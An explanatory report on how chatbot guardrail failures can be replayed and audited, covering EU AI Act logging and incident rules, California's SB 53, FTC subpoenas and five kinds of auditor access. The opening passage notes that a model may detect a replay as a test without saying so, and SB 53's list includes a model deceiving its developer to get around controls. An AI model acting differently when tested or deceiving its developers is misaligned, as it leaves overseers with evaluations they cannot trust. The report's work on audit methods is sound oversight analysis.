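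The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so engineers can't rule out that the model recognized a replay as a test by searching its reasoning for words like "test". A better check is to give a separate copy of the model the original conversation and the replay, and ask which is real. If it can't tell, the replay is less likely to contain obvious clues.

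Running the old version as a control also partly helps with this. If the old model still gives the harmful Dublin answer in 3% of replays, the replay was realistic enough to bring out the failure in that model. But a new model that never gives it may be either safer or better at detecting that the replay is a test.

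## What regulators and outside auditors can obtain

The engineer in the Dublin case can replay the request because she works for the company. A regulator or outside auditor needs the company's permission or a legal right to the same records. European regulators now have strong powers to demand records, but the law requires companies to create few of the records needed for a replay.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

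The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or as safety components of regulated products. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it can give a dangerous answer.

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, the legal text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives three purposes for these logs: finding risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the organization that uses it monitor it too. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognizes faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the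 people who verified the result. Companies with other high-risk systems have to work out which events serve the three purposes. A regulator could argue that a filter's version number belongs in the log because a new filter may be a substantial change, but the article doesn't mention filters, system prompts or seeds.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a sensitive purpose and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system on the market by its date can stay there without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. A company that changes its product every week would need good version records to show that it still qualifies for this exemption.

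The same amendment may help developers who build high-risk products on another company's model. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply with the Act. A developer could use this requirement to ask which version of the safety classifier handled each request, information that OpenAI's API doesn't currently provide.

Organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*. Some providers keep conversations for only 30 days. Even a full technical log may not be enough when people and AI systems make decisions together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and model versions don't capture. In a hiring case, such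 a log might show that the system ranked an applicant last, but not whether the recruiter read its reasons before rejecting the applicant.

### The unfinished logging standard

Engineers usually learn what a vague legal duty means in practice from technical standards. For AI logs, these will be the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and a European standard, EN 18229-1, that ties it to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development, along with a separate standard on the data that AI incident reports should contain. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard.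 If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply the standard before the first duties for high-risk systems begin.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a December summary of an earlier draft, suggests that the standard would help only partly with guardrail failures. The draft asks for error codes, severity levels, retries, fallbacks, times and component identifiers. These fields suit a crash, but when a chatbot gives an answer it should have refused, the software normally reports no error. The Dublin answer passed its filter with a score of 0.62, and every component worked as configured. The component identifiers might show which filter ran, if the company includes a filter's version in its identifier.

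The draft also sets no fixed format. Companies can adapt a sample data structure in an annex, so two chatbots could both meet the standard with logs that an auditor can't easily compare. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives more attention to changes in the system. Its contents list includes events that may indicate a substantial modification and a requirement to keep reassessing which events to log.

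### Which failures companies must report

Incident-reporting laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems have 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. This duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply.

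A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. Makers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also report serious incidents, and the European Commission has published a template for these reports. This duty has applied since August 2025, and it still applies when the model is used in a consumer app. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the July amendment, the Commission must publish an assessment of whether such codes are adequate. According to the amendment, however, the codes have limited legal effect, and a company that follows one is not presumed to have obeyed the law.

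California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

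The developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version of the New York act covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars of damage, as well as certain events that showed an increased risk of such harm.

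The Dublin complaint would not count under any of these laws unless somebody used the instructions to cause serious harm. Most of the published company failures probably wouldn't count under SB 53 either. Grok's antisemitic posts caused no catastrophe, and Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months without any known serious misuse. Safety engineers would call the filter fault a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for this. Some researchers want companies to report near misses too, but this would give officials many more reports to read.

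Regulators would also have to decide how to count chatbot incidents. If a configuration gives a forbidden answer 3% of the time and 10,000 people ask the question, it produces about 300 bad answers. Whether these are one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A law that counted them as one incident would hide the scale of the fault, but counting all 300 might make a company with good logs look worse than a company that recorded nothing.

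Even a complete report would rarely be enough to reconstruct an answer. The Commission's reporting forms have fields for start, end and detection dates, a product identifier, and software and firmware versions. Sidhu and colleagues note that "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For a chatbot, the day of the fix could itself mean the day a staged rollout began or the day it finished. Their own proposed form requires the model's name and version but has no separate field for a filter version or request ID. It is meant to start an investigation, so the company would have to keep the detailed record elsewhere. Their monitoring guidelines come much closer to what a replay needs, calling for tamper-evident logs of inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and a timestamped history of changes to safeguards.

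A company can report only the failures it finds. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, though companies may do more in private. They also cite an earlier study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were not specifically guardrail failures. Guardrail failures may be even harder to detect automatically, because the filter that should flag the problem is often the part that failed.

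### A ban that depends on a "reproducible outcome"

The EU's AI Act now makes reproducibility part of a legal test. Since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the Act has banned certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as general image tools if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

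The regulation doesn't say how often an outcome must recur to be reproducible. Suppose a tool produces a banned image in one of every 1,000 attempts. An official who tries 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing one, yet a million attempts by users would produce about 1,000. Under an accompanying explanation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A measured failure rate would test this better than a single repeat. By the rule of three, a provider would need about 3,000 attempts without a banned image to show with 95% confidence that the rate for a given prompt was below one in 1,000.

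The failures of Grok's image editor would have been much easier to reproduce. Reuters reporters obtained sexualized images in most of their attempts in January 2026, before the ban. But the ban covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would exclude many pictures of people in revealing clothes. A regulator using a test like Reuters' would have to count only the images that meet the legal definition.

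Outsiders also need permission to run some of these tests, because producing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for a researcher. The European Union allows red-teaming and evaluation to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a legal defense for that work. Outsiders without that protection would have to rely on the company's results or on the authorities.

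### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The July amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive authority to enforce the AI Act for most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this description. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok in X. National regulators remain responsible for most products built on somebody else's model.

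The office's powers are close to what the Dublin investigation needs. It can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain how the system works, and keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also inspect remotely or on site, copy records, question staff, and appoint outside experts and auditors. On-site inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, so an order for access may be more useful if the logs and engineers are in California. If a company ignores a binding request for information, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

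These powers apply only to breaches of the AI Act. If the Dublin answer explained how to pick a lock, the company might have broken its own published policy but not the law. The office can act on a complaint before opening a formal investigation. But if an Irish regulator passes on the complaint, the regulator must name the provision the company may have infringed and give good reasons for its suspicion. A user with one screenshot may struggle to supply those reasons, because most of the evidence is on the company's servers.

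The AI Office has up to four months to tell a national regulator whether it will act on a request. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the text of the Dublin request could be gone three months before the reply. An order to retain data would prevent this if it came early enough, but it couldn't restore a conversation already deleted or a filter version that nobody logged.

### New demands in the United States

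The main new federal measure is voluntary. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors must check.

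An internal control is a procedure a company uses to check itself, such as an alert when a filter stops working. An audit of such controls could have exposed the fault that left Anthropic's filters off, if it had covered the contractors' platforms. A regulator would learn much less from it about how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, because a company can follow all its procedures and still have a poor filter. The accord will be more useful for investigating individual failures if the standards require version records and logs of which safeguards ran.

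The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to produce evidence. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas in October and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony.

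The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which covers consumer chatbots whether or not a law calls them high-risk. In a deception case, the agency would compare what a company told its users with what the product did. For example, if a company advertised that its chatbot never gives minors instructions for self-harm, the FTC would want the company's internal failure rates for teenagers' accounts. The FTC can subpoena those figures if they exist, but this inquiry creates no general duty to measure them.

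### Five kinds of access

An auditor who has permission to investigate still needs the right kind of access.

| Access | What an auditor can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | What particular accounts receive on a given day | The configuration and the cause |
| API | How often a named model fails with chosen instructions | What the app's prompt, memory, router and filters would change |
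| Test account with a frozen configuration | The failure rate of one version of the real product | Whether ordinary users have that version |
| Logs on request | What happened in past cases | Whether the company kept and supplied everything |
| Supervised replay | Which component changes the failure rate | Whether the replay matches the live product |

Outsiders can test a public app, or compare apps with APIs, with little or no help from the company. Reuters did the first with Grok, and Canadian auditors at McGill did the second. The companies can then object, sometimes fairly, that the testers used the wrong version.

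A frozen test account would at least let the auditor and the company agree on which version was tested. The company would keep the account's model, prompts, filters and experiment arms fixed for, say, two weeks and give the auditor the hash of the configuration. It would also have to exempt the account from the restrictions that repeated dangerous requests normally trigger. No company seems to have published an example of such an account for a consumer app. The closest equivalent is pre-release testing, such as Apollo Research's work on GPT-6 Astra, but that takes place before the public product is final.

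A company could give the auditor a safer version than the public gets. To check, the auditor can send the same prompts from ordinary accounts. If the frozen account fails in 3 of 300 tries and the ordinary accounts fail in 15 of 300, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the true failure rates were equal. The difference might still have an innocent cause, such as an experiment, so the auditor would have to ask for the ordinary accounts' configurations.

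Only logs can show what a product told a particular person in the past. METR has access to logs under its agreement with Anthropic. An auditor with this kind of access depends on the company's search, which can go wrong even when the company acts in good faith, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins did. An auditor can test for gaps by sending requests from ordinary accounts, noting the times, and later asking for all the logs from that period. If the company's search misses a random 10% of records, 30 planted requests have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. The test won't work if the missing records all come from a system the auditor never used, as with the contractors' platforms.

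In a supervised replay, the company's engineers would restore an old configuration on its own servers while the auditor chose which parts to change. The auditor could ask for 1,000 runs with the old filter and 1,000 with the new one, and see the results without receiving a copy of either filter. This gives the best evidence of what caused a failure. Anthropic did something similar when it restarted models from saved points in the break-in transcripts, but it ran those tests itself. As with any replay, the auditor should first check that the old configuration still fails at about its original rate.

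Companies have reasonable objections to the last three kinds of access. Complete records contain trade secrets, and an account that can send dangerous requests without restriction would be a target for theft. The secure access that Ezell and colleagues propose would help protect the secrets, but an auditor often doesn't need to see them. To check whether a filter was running on Tuesday, for example, the auditor needs the log entry and the filter's hash but not its threshold.

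Privacy is harder to protect. The Dublin user can consent to the release of one conversation, but an auditor who wants a failure rate needs thousands of conversations from people who never complained. Removing names may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymized data. According to VDE, the draft logging standard would give outsiders logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Auditors could also reduce the risk by running their analysis on the company's servers and taking only the counts, though they would have to trust that the company had given them all the data.
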